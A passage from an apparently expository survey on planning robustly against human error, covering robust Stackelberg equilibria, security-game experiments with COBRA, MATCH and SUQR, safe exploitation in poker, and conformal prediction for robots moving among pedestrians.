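The follower gets 0.5 unless it plays reply 3 against strategy 1 or 2, in which case it gets nothing. An ordinary leader picks strategy 1 and hopes for a payoff of 1, but gets 0.25 if the follower chooses reply 2, which is just as good for the follower. A maximin leader picks strategy 3 and gets 0.25, to guard against reply 3 even though that reply would leave the follower with nothing under the other two strategies. For any tolerance up to 0.5, the robust leader picks strategy 2 and gets 0.5.

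These strategies resemble the three ways a robot can plan around a pedestrian. Strategy 1 is like relying on the most likely prediction, strategy 2 is like guarding only against plausible actions, and strategy 3 is like avoiding the full reachable set.

### A bound on the premium

To work out how large the premium can get, Gan and colleagues use a property of the game that they call the *inducibility gap*, Δ. It is the largest number such that, for every reply the follower has, the leader has a strategy that makes that reply better for the follower than any other by at least Δ. In Pita and colleagues' game, always playing a makes c better by 1, and always playing b makes d better by 2. The gap is the smaller of these, so Δ = 1.

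If the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and ε is less than Δ, then

R(ε) ≥ S − ε/Δ

where S is the leader's payoff at the ordinary optimum. The proof constructs a strategy that achieves this:

1. Let x* be the ordinary optimal strategy and j* the follower's reply to it. Against x*, j* is at least as good for the follower as any other reply.
2. By the definition of Δ, there is some strategy x′ against which j* is better than every other reply by at least Δ.
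3. Let the leader play x′ with probability ε/Δ and x* otherwise. The follower's advantage from j* is the average of its advantages against the two strategies, which is at least (ε/Δ) × Δ = ε.
4. Every other reply now costs the follower at least ε, so j* is the only one left in the set.
5. The leader earns at least (1 − ε/Δ)S, even if x′ itself earns nothing. Since S is at most 1, this is no less than S − ε/Δ.

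In the 2×2 game, x* plays a with probability 2/3 and x′ always plays b, which gives d an advantage of 2. To get a margin of 0.3, the leader mixes x′ into x* with a weight of 15 percent. The mixture plays a with probability 0.85 × 2/3 = 0.567, which is the same strategy as before. The leader loses 15 percent of the difference between 3.67 and 3, which is the premium of 0.1.

The general bound is much looser. The leader's payoffs in this game range from 1 to 4, a span of 3, so the theorem allows a premium of up to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The bound must also cover games where x′ earns the leader the lowest possible payoff, whereas here x′ earns 3. It also uses the smallest advantage the leader can create for any reply, but the proof needs only the advantage of j*, which is why the premium in the table keeps growing smoothly up to ε = 2 even though Δ is only 1.

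For a robot, the theorem mainly shows that guarding loses little efficiency when the robot's behaviour can make the expected human action clearly the best one. Bajcsy's pedestrian ignores the robot, so the robot can't make a different heading best. The inducibility gap is therefore negative, and the bound is uninformative. In the three-heading example, the second-best step lengthens the walk by 0.26 metres. With a tolerance below 0.26 metres, the robot guards against only the best step and loses no efficiency. Just above that, it must also keep clear of the step straight ahead, and how much efficiency it loses depends entirely on the shape of the room. A driver who watches the robot and responds is much closer to the follower in the theorem.

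### Smooth declines and sudden drops

Raising the tolerance ε can only add replies to the set, so it never increases R(ε). R(ε) lies between the ordinary payoff and the maximin value, and equals the maximin value once ε exceeds every difference between the follower's payoffs.

If Δ is positive, R(ε) approaches the ordinary payoff as ε shrinks to zero, but it may not if Δ is zero. Suppose the leader has only one strategy and the follower has two equally good replies, one of which gives the leader 1 and the other 0. The ordinary payoff is 1, because the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor, but R(ε) is 0 for every positive ε.

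The guaranteed payoff changes continuously while the tolerance ε is below Δ, but can drop suddenly beyond it. Gan and colleagues give an example with five strategies and five replies, in which both players earn nothing unless the reply matches the strategy. For the five matches, the leader earns 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, while the follower earns Δ, 2Δ, 3Δ, 4Δ and 1, with Δ small. The leader's best match therefore gives the follower the weakest reason to cooperate. Once ε passes Δ, the leader has to give up that match, and the guaranteed payoff falls from 1 to 0.8. It then falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 as ε passes 2Δ, 3Δ and 4Δ.

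Increasing the tolerance can also leave the guaranteed payoff unchanged over part of the range. Gan and colleagues describe a game that, with Δ = 0.4, guarantees the leader a payoff of 1 for any tolerance up to 0.1. The guarantee then falls steadily to 0.8 at a tolerance of 0.2 and stays there until 0.4. A leader who already plans for a tolerance of 0.2 might as well plan for 0.4. So it is worth computing the payoff for a range of tolerances before choosing one.

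Gan and colleagues include in the set only replies that cost the follower strictly less than ε. If a cost of exactly 0.3 also counted, c would still be in the set at x = 0.567, and the leader would need a slightly lower x. No best strategy would then exist, because any x below 0.567 could be improved by moving slightly closer to 0.567. With the strict rule, they prove that a robust equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many actions. Pita and colleagues' earlier method assumes the follower chooses the worst reply for the leader among those inside the tolerance, but the reply that suits the leader when the cost exactly equals the tolerance. Gan and colleagues consider this inconsistent.

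### How hard the robust strategy is to find

A computer can find the ordinary optimum quickly, at least when there is only one type of follower. The robust version is much harder, because the leader has to decide which group of replies to keep out of the set, and the number of possible groups doubles with each reply. Gan and colleagues prove that even getting within 1/(2n) of the best guaranteed payoff, where n is the number of replies, is NP-hard. (No efficient method exists for such problems unless P = NP.)

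Their exact method solves one linear program for each combination of a group of replies, the follower's favourite reply in that group, and the leader's least favourite reply in it. With 8 replies, this means 4,608 small programs, which a computer can handle easily. With 30 replies, the number rises to about 250 billion.

They also give an approximation method whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. It rounds the leader's probabilities to a grid, then searches around each grid point, because a tiny change in the probabilities can push a bad reply out of the set. The result is mainly theoretical, since with 10 leader actions, 8 replies and an accuracy of 0.1, the grid has more than 70 trillion points.

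When ε is well below Δ, the leader can use the much simpler mixture from the proof. It is quick to compute once the leader knows the ordinary optimum, and it comes within ε/Δ of the best guaranteed payoff. The hard cases are those where the leader wants a lot of protection but has little influence over the follower.

### When the payoffs themselves are uncertain

So far the leader has known the follower's payoffs exactly, which is unrealistic when the follower is a person. Gan and colleagues also study a leader who estimates both players' payoffs from noisy samples. If every estimate is within e of the true payoff, the estimated difference in payoff between two replies can be wrong by up to 2e. The leader can allow for this by solving the estimated game with a tolerance of ε + 2e. In the 2×2 game, estimates accurate to 0.1 would raise the tolerance from 0.3 to 0.5 and the premium from 0.10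 to 0.17.

Halving e takes about four times as many samples. The leader's loss from estimation error shrinks along with e below Δ, but it may not shrink at all at or above Δ, because even a tiny error can put the leader on the wrong side of a sudden drop in payoff. For any number of samples, Gan and colleagues construct a game in which every learning method has at least a one-in-three chance of losing half of the payoff range.

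Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, treat this uncertainty more directly, in games with several moves. The leader knows only an interval for each of the follower's payoffs and plans for the worst case within those intervals. The follower still chooses optimally, given the true payoffs. In another version, the follower looks only a few moves ahead and judges the resulting positions by a rule the leader knows imperfectly. A utility tolerance can cover a wrong payoff and an ordinary mistake together if their combined effect stays within ε.

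### When guarding is free

Pita and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, where the follower's gain is always the leader's loss, guarding against near-optimal replies does not reduce the leader's payoff. The follower's best reply is already the worst one for the leader, and if the follower chooses another, the leader gains whatever the follower gives up. The ordinary optimal strategy therefore guarantees its payoff against every reply, so the robust leader can use it whatever the tolerance.

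If the two players' payoffs are identical, guarding is nearly unnecessary for a different reason. A reply that lowers the follower's payoff by less than ε also lowers the leader's by less than ε. The danger arises in games where the players' interests partly align. In the 2×2 game, the leader relies on the follower's self-interest to produce d, and a mistake can lower the leader's payoff by 2 without lowering the follower's at all.

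A robot among pedestrians is usually in this position. The person and the robot both want to avoid a collision, but the robot's model of the person may count only the length of the walk. By that measure, a step straight ahead instead of towards A is a minor error, even though it might put the person in front of the robot. Treating the person as an opponent in a zero-sum game would justify staying out of the full reachable set, but it would ignore that people mostly do what suits them.

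The zero-sum result also depends on there being only one follower. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studies a leader facing several followers, who settle on an equilibrium among themselves, meaning a combination of choices that none of them can improve on alone. There may be more than one equilibrium, and in the standard theory the leader can assume the followers will settle on the one most convenient for the leader.

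In one of their examples, two followers each choose 0 or 1 and earn something only if they match. The leader loses whatever they earn in total, so the payoffs sum to zero:

| | Both followers choose 0 | Both choose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's option 0 | Leader earns −4 | Leader earns −6 |
| Leader's option 1 | Leader earns −2 | Leader earns −200 |

An optimistic leader picks option 1 hoping for −2, but should expect −200, because the followers would earn 100 each by both choosing 1 and only 1 each by both choosing 0. A robust leader picks option 0 and loses at most 6. With one follower, a departure from the best reply could only have helped the leader, but two followers can move together to an equilibrium that is better for both of them and far worse for the leader.

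Another of their examples shows that near-optimal behaviour can matter even when the tolerance is extremely small. Two followers each pick a number that is zero or greater. Both earn a payoff that approaches 1 as both numbers grow, but they earn nothing if either number is zero. The only exact equilibrium is for both to pick zero, because a follower facing a positive number has no best choice and can always do slightly better by raising their own number. Followers who accept a payoff a tiny amount below the best will both pick enormous numbers. A leader who plans for the exact equilibrium expects 4 and ends up with about 0, while one who plans for near-equilibria can get about 1.

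This contrasts with the smooth behaviour that Gan and colleagues prove for a single follower with finitely many replies and a positive Δ. To account for cases where this smoothness fails, Li and colleagues define the leader's value as the limit of the robust payoff as the tolerance shrinks to zero. They also develop the theory for continuous-time games, but the last part of their solution is heuristic, and they leave a rigorous treatment for later work. For a robot in a crowd, their examples suggest that guarding against each person's errors separately may not be enough if people also respond to one another.

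### Mistakes with a fixed probability

The robust equilibrium does not account for how likely a mistake is. Reinhard Selten's older *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* assumes that every player has a small chance of playing any action by accident, and keeps only equilibria that remain as this chance shrinks to zero. Ganzfried (2022) argues in *Safe Equilibrium* that a planner may want to allow for a much larger chance of error in driving or national security, where ignoring irrational behaviour may lead to deaths.

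His alternative lets the planner choose a probability q that the opponent does the worst possible thing. Otherwise the opponent responds optimally. With q = 0 this is the standard equilibrium of a game in which both players move at once, and with q = 1 it is maximin. Ganzfried illustrates it with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
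|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0 | −1 |
| You go straight | 1 | −10 |

Going straight is worthwhile only if the other driver goes straight less than 10 percent of the time. In the standard equilibrium with random choices, both drivers swerve with probability 0.9. This remains a solution as long as q, the probability that the other driver recklessly goes straight, is at most 0.1, because that driver can go straight less often the rest of the time and keep the total at 10 percent. Above this break-even probability, the best policy changes all at once to always swerving.

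As Ganzfried points out, an "irrational" opponent may simply value an outcome differently, like the pedestrian with an unmodelled goal.

In Pita and colleagues' game, however, a slip to c lowers the leader's payoff by 2 whatever x is. If slips happen with a fixed small probability, the leader can't reduce the expected loss from them by changing x, and should keep it at 2/3. Lowering x makes sense only if people are more likely to make a mistake when they lose less by it.

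### Mistakes that depend on their cost

*Quantal response* models, including the noisy-rational model, make exactly this assumption. In the 2×2 game, the noisy-rational model gives

P(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(2 − 3x)))

At the ordinary optimum, c and d are equally good for the follower, so P(c) is one half for every finite β. The leader then earns 2.67 on average, less than the 3 available from always playing b to a fairly rational follower. A leader who knows β can do better:

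| | β = 10 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Robust strategy with ε = 0.3 | 3.47 | 2.86 |
| Best strategy for this β | 3.50 | 3.10 |
| Margin in the best strategy | 0.41 | 1.15 |

At β = 10, the robust strategy is almost as good as the best one, although the leader needs no probabilities to compute it. At β = 2, the follower often makes mistakes larger than 0.3, so the tolerance is too small. Knowing β would help, but a leader who assumes β = 10 when it is really 2 loses about 0.19 compared with the best strategy, and the opposite error loses about 0.21. Choosing ε still requires judging how erratic people are, but the leader only has to decide how large a mistake to allow for rather than specify a full distribution of mistakes.

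### Exploiting a model without trusting it

Poker programs face a similar choice. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so an equilibrium strategy is safe whatever mistakes the opponent makes, but it doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent. To win more, a program needs a model of how that opponent plays, and the model may be wrong.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, first measured how badly a strategy built to exploit one opponent can do against others. They built strategies to exploit particular programs at a form of Texas Hold'em, then played each strategy against eight opponents, including its target. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. The strategy built to exploit a weak program called A60 won 2,170 against it, but averaged a loss of 142 over all eight opponents.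 A near-equilibrium strategy won only 93 against A60, but lost to none of the others and averaged a gain of 56.

Even a small error in the model reduced winnings substantially. Two of the opponent programs used the same method and differed only in how long their designers had run it. Against the second program, a strategy built to exploit the first won about 30 percent less than a strategy built to exploit the second.

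Johanson and colleagues' solution is the *restricted Nash response*. The program assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever is best for them. At p = 1, the program assumes the opponent always follows the model, and at p = 0 it plays an equilibrium strategy. Here 1 − p corresponds to the previous section's η, the doubt about the model, and the free opponent represents a pessimistic assumption about what happens if the model is wrong.

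Johanson and colleagues prove that, for any p above zero, the resulting strategy does best against the model among all strategies with at most a certain worst-case loss. (Poker researchers call these strategies "ε-safe", but their ε limits the player's own loss, whereas the utility tolerance limits the opponent's mistake.) A designer can therefore reach the same strategies by setting either a degree of trust in the model or a limit on losses. When they varied p against two of the programs, giving up a little of the profit from the model greatly reduced the worst-case loss. This suggests that a planner who trusts a model completely can gain some protection with little loss of performance, though poker winnings are a poor guide to how much time a robot would lose.

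A stricter approach allows no expected loss compared with equilibrium play. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes *safe exploitation* as taking advantage of an opponent's errors while guaranteeing at least the value of the game. *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) studies this idea for repeated games. Ganzfried later explains that a player can change the permitted worst-case loss from round to round and still keep the overall guarantee.

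The guarantee is difficult to apply in large games, where programs can only approximate an equilibrium and so can already lose something to a perfect opponent. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) allows for this with a looser standard called adaptation safety. A robot's designer has less room for such a compromise in one respect, because arriving early on later trips can't make up for an injury the way a poker player's next thousand hands can make up for a bad one.

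## Do strategies that allow for human error do better against real people?

Between 2010 and 2013, researchers mainly at the University of Southern California tested these strategies on people in *security games*. In each game, a computer (the leader) committed to a random schedule for a few guards, and a person (the follower) played an attacker who picked one target. Airport police in Los Angeles were already using such schedules, produced by software that assumed attackers always choose the best target for themselves.

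### COBRA's two corrections

Pita and colleagues, whose 2×2 game appeared in the previous section, designed an alternative called COBRA, which changes the standard planner in two ways. It plans for the worst reply within a utility tolerance ε, as the robust leader does. It also corrects for *anchoring*. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about a set of possible events tend to treat them as equally likely, and give up this assumption slowly as evidence comes in. COBRA therefore assumes that an attacker perceives each target's chance of having a guard as

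perceived chance = α × average chance + (1 − α) × true chance

With three guards and eight doors, the average chance that a door is guarded is 37.5 percent. If α = 0.5, a door guarded 60 percent of the time seems to the attacker to be guarded 49 percent of the time. COBRA uses the perceived chances to predict what the attacker will do, and the true ones to work out what the guards will earn.

For the experiment, Pita and colleagues turned the airport's eight terminals into eight doors with treasure behind them, guarded by three pirates. Each door had its own reward for a successful theft and penalty for getting caught, and the pirates had separate payoffs. There were four sets of payoffs ("reward structures"). In the first three, a small departure from the attacker's best reply could badly hurt the pirates. The potential harm was greatest in structure 1 and smallest in structure 3. Structure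 4 was zero-sum.

People chose a door after seeing 0, 5 or 20 rounds of guarding, or the exact probabilities. They faced six schedules: the standard one, maximin, a uniformly random one, and three versions of COBRA with ε = 2.5. One version had no anchoring correction, one lowered α as people saw more, and one kept α fixed. In the main experiment, 178 engineering students played 2,480 games, and in a follow-up on α, another 40 played 480. Each point was worth 15 cents.

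### What the tolerance contributed

The door-by-door payoffs in structure 1 show why the standard schedule did badly. (The attacker's values below follow from the published schedules and payoffs.)

| Door | Standard: attacker's value | Standard: guards' payoff | Tolerance only: attacker's value | Tolerance only: guards' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −5.00 | 0.8 | −4.58 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.97 | 0.8 | −0.42 |
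| 3 | 1.4 | 0.36 | 3.3 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 1.4 | −1.38 | 0.8 | −0.79 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 1.8 | −0.36 |
| 6 | 1.0 | −1.00 | 0.8 | −0.86 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 2.3 | −0.36 |
| 8 | 1.4 | −4.57 | 0.8 | −3.69 |

Under the standard schedule, six doors are equally good for the attacker, but the guards' payoff from them ranges from 0.39 to −4.57. The planner assumes attackers will break the tie in the guards' favour by choosing door 7. Five of the 40 people who saw the exact probabilities chose it. The guards averaged −2.19, worse than the −1.63 guaranteed by the maximin schedule.

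With the tolerance, the computer makes doors 3, 5 and 7 clearly better for the attacker than the rest. It does this partly by leaving door 3 unguarded 79 percent of the time, since the guards lose only 1 point from a theft there. Of the 40 people who faced this schedule with exact probabilities, 28 chose one of those three doors.

The tolerance did not help everywhere. In structure 3, when people saw the exact probabilities, the standard schedule beat every other, including the one with only a tolerance. The break-even rule explains the difference:

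| With exact probabilities | Structure 1 | Structure 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guards' payoff if attackers reply as the standard planner assumes | 0.39 | −0.21 |
| Guards' actual average with the standard schedule | −2.19 | −1.50 |
| Loss from people's actual choices | 2.58 | 1.29 |
| Premium for a tolerance of 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.45 |

In structure 3, only a quarter of people chose the door the standard planner assumed, but the other people's mistakes lost the guards only 1.29 points. Guarding against those mistakes required giving up 1.45 points. In the zero-sum structure, the tolerance for error leaves the schedule unchanged, as the theory predicts.

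The tolerance alone also raised the guards' average in structure 2 when people saw 20 rounds or the exact probabilities. But for structures 1 and 2, Pita and colleagues tested the significance of the versions with anchoring, so the evidence for the tolerance by itself is weaker than their main results suggest.

### What anchoring contributed

The anchoring correction had its clearest effect on people who had seen none of the guards' schedule. Because their choices couldn't depend on it, Pita and colleagues could score every schedule against the same 40 choices. In structure 2, increasing α from 0 to 1 while keeping the tolerance at 2.5 raised the guards' average score from −1.46 to 0.70.

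That gain comes from exploiting a mistake rather than guarding against one. At α = 1 the computer assumes that people think every door is equally likely to have a guard, and so will go for the biggest rewards. In structure 2 it therefore posts the three guards permanently at the three doors with the highest rewards, and anyone who had watched a few rounds would choose another door.

More surprisingly, some anchoring correction also helped when people saw the exact probabilities. In structure 1, COBRA with α = 0.37 averaged −0.33, and 38 of 40 people chose one of the five doors where the guards lost only 0.30. Pita and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to reason about guards spread thinly over many doors. The improvement from −2.19 to −0.33 in this structure therefore comes from both corrections together. In structure 3, a further trial with α = 0.5 averaged −1.35, slightly better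 than the standard schedule's −1.50.

Pita and colleagues' significance tests came out as follows:

| | Nothing seen | 5 or 20 rounds seen | Exact probabilities seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures 1 and 2 | COBRA with anchoring beat the standard schedule | COBRA with fixed α beat every other schedule | COBRA with fixed α beat every other schedule |
| Structure 3 | COBRA with anchoring beat the standard schedule | No significant difference between COBRA with anchoring and the standard schedule | The standard schedule beat every other |
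| Structure 4 (zero-sum) | No significant difference from the standard schedule | COBRA with anchoring was best after 5 rounds and gained nothing after 20 | No gain from COBRA |

Each schedule was tested on 40 people and payoffs varied widely, so these tests could easily have missed small differences. The choice of structures also favoured COBRA, because in three of the four, near-optimal replies can do the guards a lot of harm.

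### MATCH: a limit that grows with the mistake

COBRA protects against every reply within the tolerance but not against any outside it. In the tolerance-only schedule above, an attacker who picks door 1 instead of door 3 gives up 2.5 points, which puts that choice just outside the tolerance, and the guards lose 4.2.

MATCH, which Pita, John and colleagues introduced in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), replaces this cutoff with "graduated" robustness. For every target, it requires that

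guards' extra loss ≤ m × attacker's sacrifice

Both sides of the rule are measured relative to the attacker's best target, and m is a ratio the designer chooses. (The paper calls this ratio β, but here β stands for the rationality parameter.) With m = 1, if an attacker gives up 2.5 points, the guards can lose at most 2.5 points more than they would against the best reply, so the computer would have to guard door 1 more heavily. The standard schedule breaks the rule by much more at door 8, because an attacker who chooses it instead of door 7 loses nothing, while the guards lose nearly 5 more points. Setting m to 0 gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin, and a very large m gives the ordinary optimum.

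The main competitor was BRQR, a planner that assumes a noisy-rational attacker and computes the best schedule against that model. It also protects less against large mistakes than against small ones, but it needs a value for the rationality parameter, which was estimated at about 0.76 per point in an earlier experiment.

A two-page abstract by Pita, John and colleagues (2012), with the same title as the full paper, outlines a study of 253 people and 5,956 games that includes limited observation, but gives no results. The full paper reports a larger study of 363 people, 8,823 games and 104 reward structures, in which everyone saw the exact probabilities. *The Human Element* (Pita, 2012) describes this larger study in more detail. The players were paid online workers, and Pita dropped those who failed two games with an obvious best choice.

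In 100 new reward structures, MATCH with m = 1 did significantly better than BRQR in 42 and significantly worse in 6. The other 52 showed no significant difference. If the two planners were equally good, chance would have produced about five significant differences in total, so chance does not explain MATCH's lead. In the four structures from earlier work, MATCH did better in two and tied in two.

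A goodness-of-fit test rejected the predictions of BRQR's model of people in 83 of the 100 structures. In the other 17, BRQR won three times, MATCH won twice, and 12 were draws.

To test whether BRQR would do better with a better value of its rationality parameter, Pita refitted the parameter for each of 15 structures, using the choices people had already made there. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. When 41 new people played these games, MATCH still won 8 and drew 7. Refitting didn't turn any of BRQR's earlier losses into wins, but the result isn't a fair overall score for a refitted BRQR, because all 15 structures came from the 42 that MATCH had won before.

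### A better model fights back

These results seemed to favour robust planning over modelling people. But BRQR had tested only one model, in which errors are random and people otherwise judge targets by expected value. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the random errors and changed what people value. Their model, *subjective utility quantal response* (SUQR), gives each target the score

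score = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

where the penalty is a negative number. The score takes the place of βQ(u) in the noisy-rational model. Unlike expected value, the score adds the chance and the payoffs instead of multiplying them, as someone might who glances at each number and forms a rough impression.

The weights imply that people avoid guards more than expected value would justify. Suppose a target has a reward of 5 and a penalty of −5, and the chance that it is guarded rises from 40 to 50 percent. An attacker who maximises expected value would need 2 extra points of reward to find it as attractive as before. According to SUQR, people would need about 2.7.

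Nguyen and colleagues fitted the three weights to only ten games played by 33 people, then tested the model on the 100 structures from the MATCH study. By their count, the predictions fitted people's choices in 51 percent of the structures, compared with 8 percent for the ordinary noisy-rational model. Adding the guards' own payoffs to the score didn't improve the fit.

They also compared a planner that best-responds to SUQR with MATCH, on 22 new structures with at least 45 players for each game. They then gave MATCH some of the same information, by measuring the attacker's sacrifice with SUQR's score, by using SUQR to choose m, or both. Each cell counts significant wins, with the remaining structures drawn:

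| Version of MATCH | Against original MATCH | Against the SUQR planner |
|---|---|---|
| Original, m = 1 | – | Lost 13, won 1 |
| SUQR's score | Won 11, lost 3 | Lost 8, won 2 |
| m chosen with SUQR | Won 6, lost 1 | Lost 8, won 2 |
| Both | Won 8, lost 1 | Lost 5, won 3 |

So planning with a good model beat robust planning with a poor one, but most of the difference disappeared when the robust planner also used the good model. With both changes, MATCH tied with the SUQR planner in 14 of 22 structures. A robust planner still needs a model of what people value to determine which mistakes are small, and so does a robot with a plausible set.

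The SUQR planner had an advantage in these trials because its weights came from the same kind of game and player. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested it, with the same weights, on serving and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, who were more rational than the online workers. The SUQR planner still did significantly better than the standard planner, but its advantage over MATCH was more limited. It also beat MATCH in a larger game with online workers, and improved further with more data. In all, 547 people played 11,102 games.

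Later work refined the model but did not settle the dispute. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* reports that combining SUQR with prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities, predicted players' behaviour even better. However, the players distorted probabilities differently from the way prospect theory describes.

An and Tambe (2012) report that the US Coast Guard had used schedules based on quantal response in the port of Boston since April 2011, and later in New York. Pita reports that the Coast Guard was also evaluating one of his robust planners. This shows that an agency found such schedules practical, but attacks on ports are much too rare for anyone to tell which approach prevents more of them.

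### From attackers to pedestrians and drivers

The players in these games wanted something the guards wanted to prevent. Pita generated payoffs with correlations between the two sides from −0.9 to 0, and left out positive correlations because they make little sense for an attacker. A pedestrian and a robot, however, both lose from a collision, so people who have noticed the robot will tend to avoid the mistakes that would be worst for it. This makes guarding against mistakes less valuable than in a security game. Shared interests don't prevent these mistakes when the person hasn't seen the robot or expects it to stop.

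COBRA and MATCH also get much of their advantage from changing what people choose. COBRA, for example, leaves door 3 open to draw attackers away from more valuable doors. A car can do something similar by slowing early, so that a watching pedestrian's best choice is clearly to cross in front of it. The restricted reachable set can't gain this way, because Bajcsy's pedestrian ignores the robot. The gains from exploiting anchoring apply even less to robots, because a robot has no reason to profit from a pedestrian's false beliefs about where it will go.

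Players in these games also had a table of payoffs and unlimited time, and a bad choice cost them a few dollars at most, while a pedestrian has no such table, may have only a second to decide, and can get hurt. Time pressure probably causes more errors and the risk of injury probably prevents some, so a designer can't use the error rates in these games to predict how often people will step in front of a robot.

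The results about models are more useful. The best-fitting rationality parameter, β, ranged from 0.01 to 1.39 in games with the same eight gates, so a value measured in one corridor may be badly wrong in the next. SUQR's weights, by contrast, worked on new payoffs, on different players and in a larger game. For a robot, the equivalent would be to find out what walkers care about besides distance, such as keeping clear of other people or staying on a smooth surface, before putting much effort into tuning β.

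## How should the line between plausible and negligible actions be set?

Even when the model includes what walkers care about, the designer must still choose the action threshold δ, and a hand-picked value doesn't guarantee a fixed level of safety. At δ = 0.2, coverage falls from 83 to 62 percent of steps if the standard deviation of real headings is 70 degrees instead of 45, and the planner cannot detect the change. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) point out that planners built on Bayesian models of people, including those of Fisac and Bansal and their colleagues, have no valid safety guarantee without strong assumptions about human behaviour. Lindemann and colleagues instead use recordings of what people did to set the line between plausible and negligible actions.

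### Ranking past errors

Their method, *split conformal prediction*, turns a predictor's past errors into a safety distance:

1. Train the predictor on some of the recorded walks and keep the rest for calibration.
2. For each calibration walk, predict where the person will be in, say, two seconds, and measure how far off the prediction was. This distance is the walk's score.
3. Sort the k scores from smallest to largest. Take the one whose rank is (k + 1) × (1 − error target), rounded up.
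4. Draw a disc with that radius around each new prediction, and keep the robot out of it.

With 99 calibration walks and an error target of 5 percent, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the designer uses the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.7 metres, the robot stays 0.7 metres away from each predicted position, plus whatever room the two bodies need.

This works if the 99 old walks and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning every order of the 100 is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the smallest 95. A poor predictor produces large discs, but they still contain the person 95 percent of the time. With fewer than 19 old walks, the required rank is higher than the number of errors, so the radius is infinite.

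A designer can calibrate δ in the same way. The designer scores each recorded walk by the highest threshold at which the restricted reachable set still contains the whole walk, then sets δ to the fifth lowest of the 99 scores. A new walk then has at least a 95 percent chance of staying inside the set, even if the bell curve is wrong. The choice of units no longer matters, because switching from radians to degrees rescales every score along with δ. The calibration walks must be separate from those used to build the model. Otherwise the share of new walks inside the set can fall well short of the target, as it did with Driggs-Campbell and colleagues' bands.

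Covering a whole walk requires more data than covering one moment. Lindemann and colleagues divide the error target among the time steps, so a 5 percent target over 20 steps leaves 0.25 percent for each and needs at least 399 calibration walks. They calibrated the method on 2,000 simulated scenes with three pedestrians and tested it on 500 new ones. The pedestrians stayed inside the predicted regions throughout in 498 of the new scenes, although 475 would have met the target. The method is this cautious because dividing the target guards against the worst case, in which misses at different steps never happen in the same scene. Scoring each walk by its largest error removes the need to divide the target.

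In a second test, a simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and violated its safety distance in one of 100 runs. Lindemann and colleagues had softened the safety constraint and used the smallest of several calibrated radii, so their theorem doesn't strictly cover this result.

### What 95 percent coverage means

The guarantee is an average over both the new case and the calibration data (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), so a designer who calibrates once may get lower coverage from an unlucky set of recordings. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives a formula for the coverage that a single calibration set provides. With 99 walks and the 95th smallest score as the threshold, about one calibration set in ten gives a true coverage below 92 percent, and about one in a hundred gives less than 89 percent.

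It also averages over people and situations. Suppose 95 percent of people walk more or less straight through a corridor and 5 percent turn back halfway. A set that always contains the first group and never contains the second has exactly 95 percent coverage. Somebody who habitually turns back gets no protection on any day. Calibrating separately for corridors and lobbies would help if the difference lies in the place, but each place then needs its own recordings. (The next section covers what a planner can learn about one person during an encounter.)

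### Widening the region after a miss

Behaviour can also drift, for example when a building's lunch hour changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, handle this by adjusting the error target as results come in. The planner replaces the 5 percent in the ranking step with a working value a, and after each prediction updates it by

new a = a + s × (0.05 − miss)

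where miss is 1 if the person left the region and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers a, which widens the next region. Each hit narrows the region slightly. The step size s sets how fast this happens. At 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used on stock-market data, it takes 19 hits to cancel one miss.

The long-run miss rate approaches 5 percent however people behave, even if they react to the robot. If a starts at 0.05, the miss rate after T predictions is within (0.95 + s)/(sT) of that target. With s = 0.005, getting within one percentage point can take 19,100 predictions, or more than two and a half hours at two predictions a second. With s = 0.1, it takes at most 1,050 predictions, but a single miss moves a from 0.05 to −0.045, and the planner must then treat the whole floor as occupied for about the next ten predictions.

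*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee, because it holds only on average over the stream of data. A planner could satisfy it by blocking the entire floor 95 percent of the time and blocking nothing the other 5 percent. Misses can also cluster at the worst moments, such as when someone turns towards the robot, because the region widens only after the person has left it.

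*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) used the method in a motion planner and tried it on a drone avoiding a flying frisbee. The planner has to wait two seconds to score a prediction of where something will be two seconds from now. The guarantee therefore covers only predictions one time step ahead, but a robot that needs a few seconds to get out of the way depends on predictions further ahead.

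### Bounding harm instead of misses

Both methods count every miss equally, whether the person steps away from the robot or in front of it. *Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, limits the average of a loss that the designer chooses. The designer tries settings from least to most cautious and takes the first one for which

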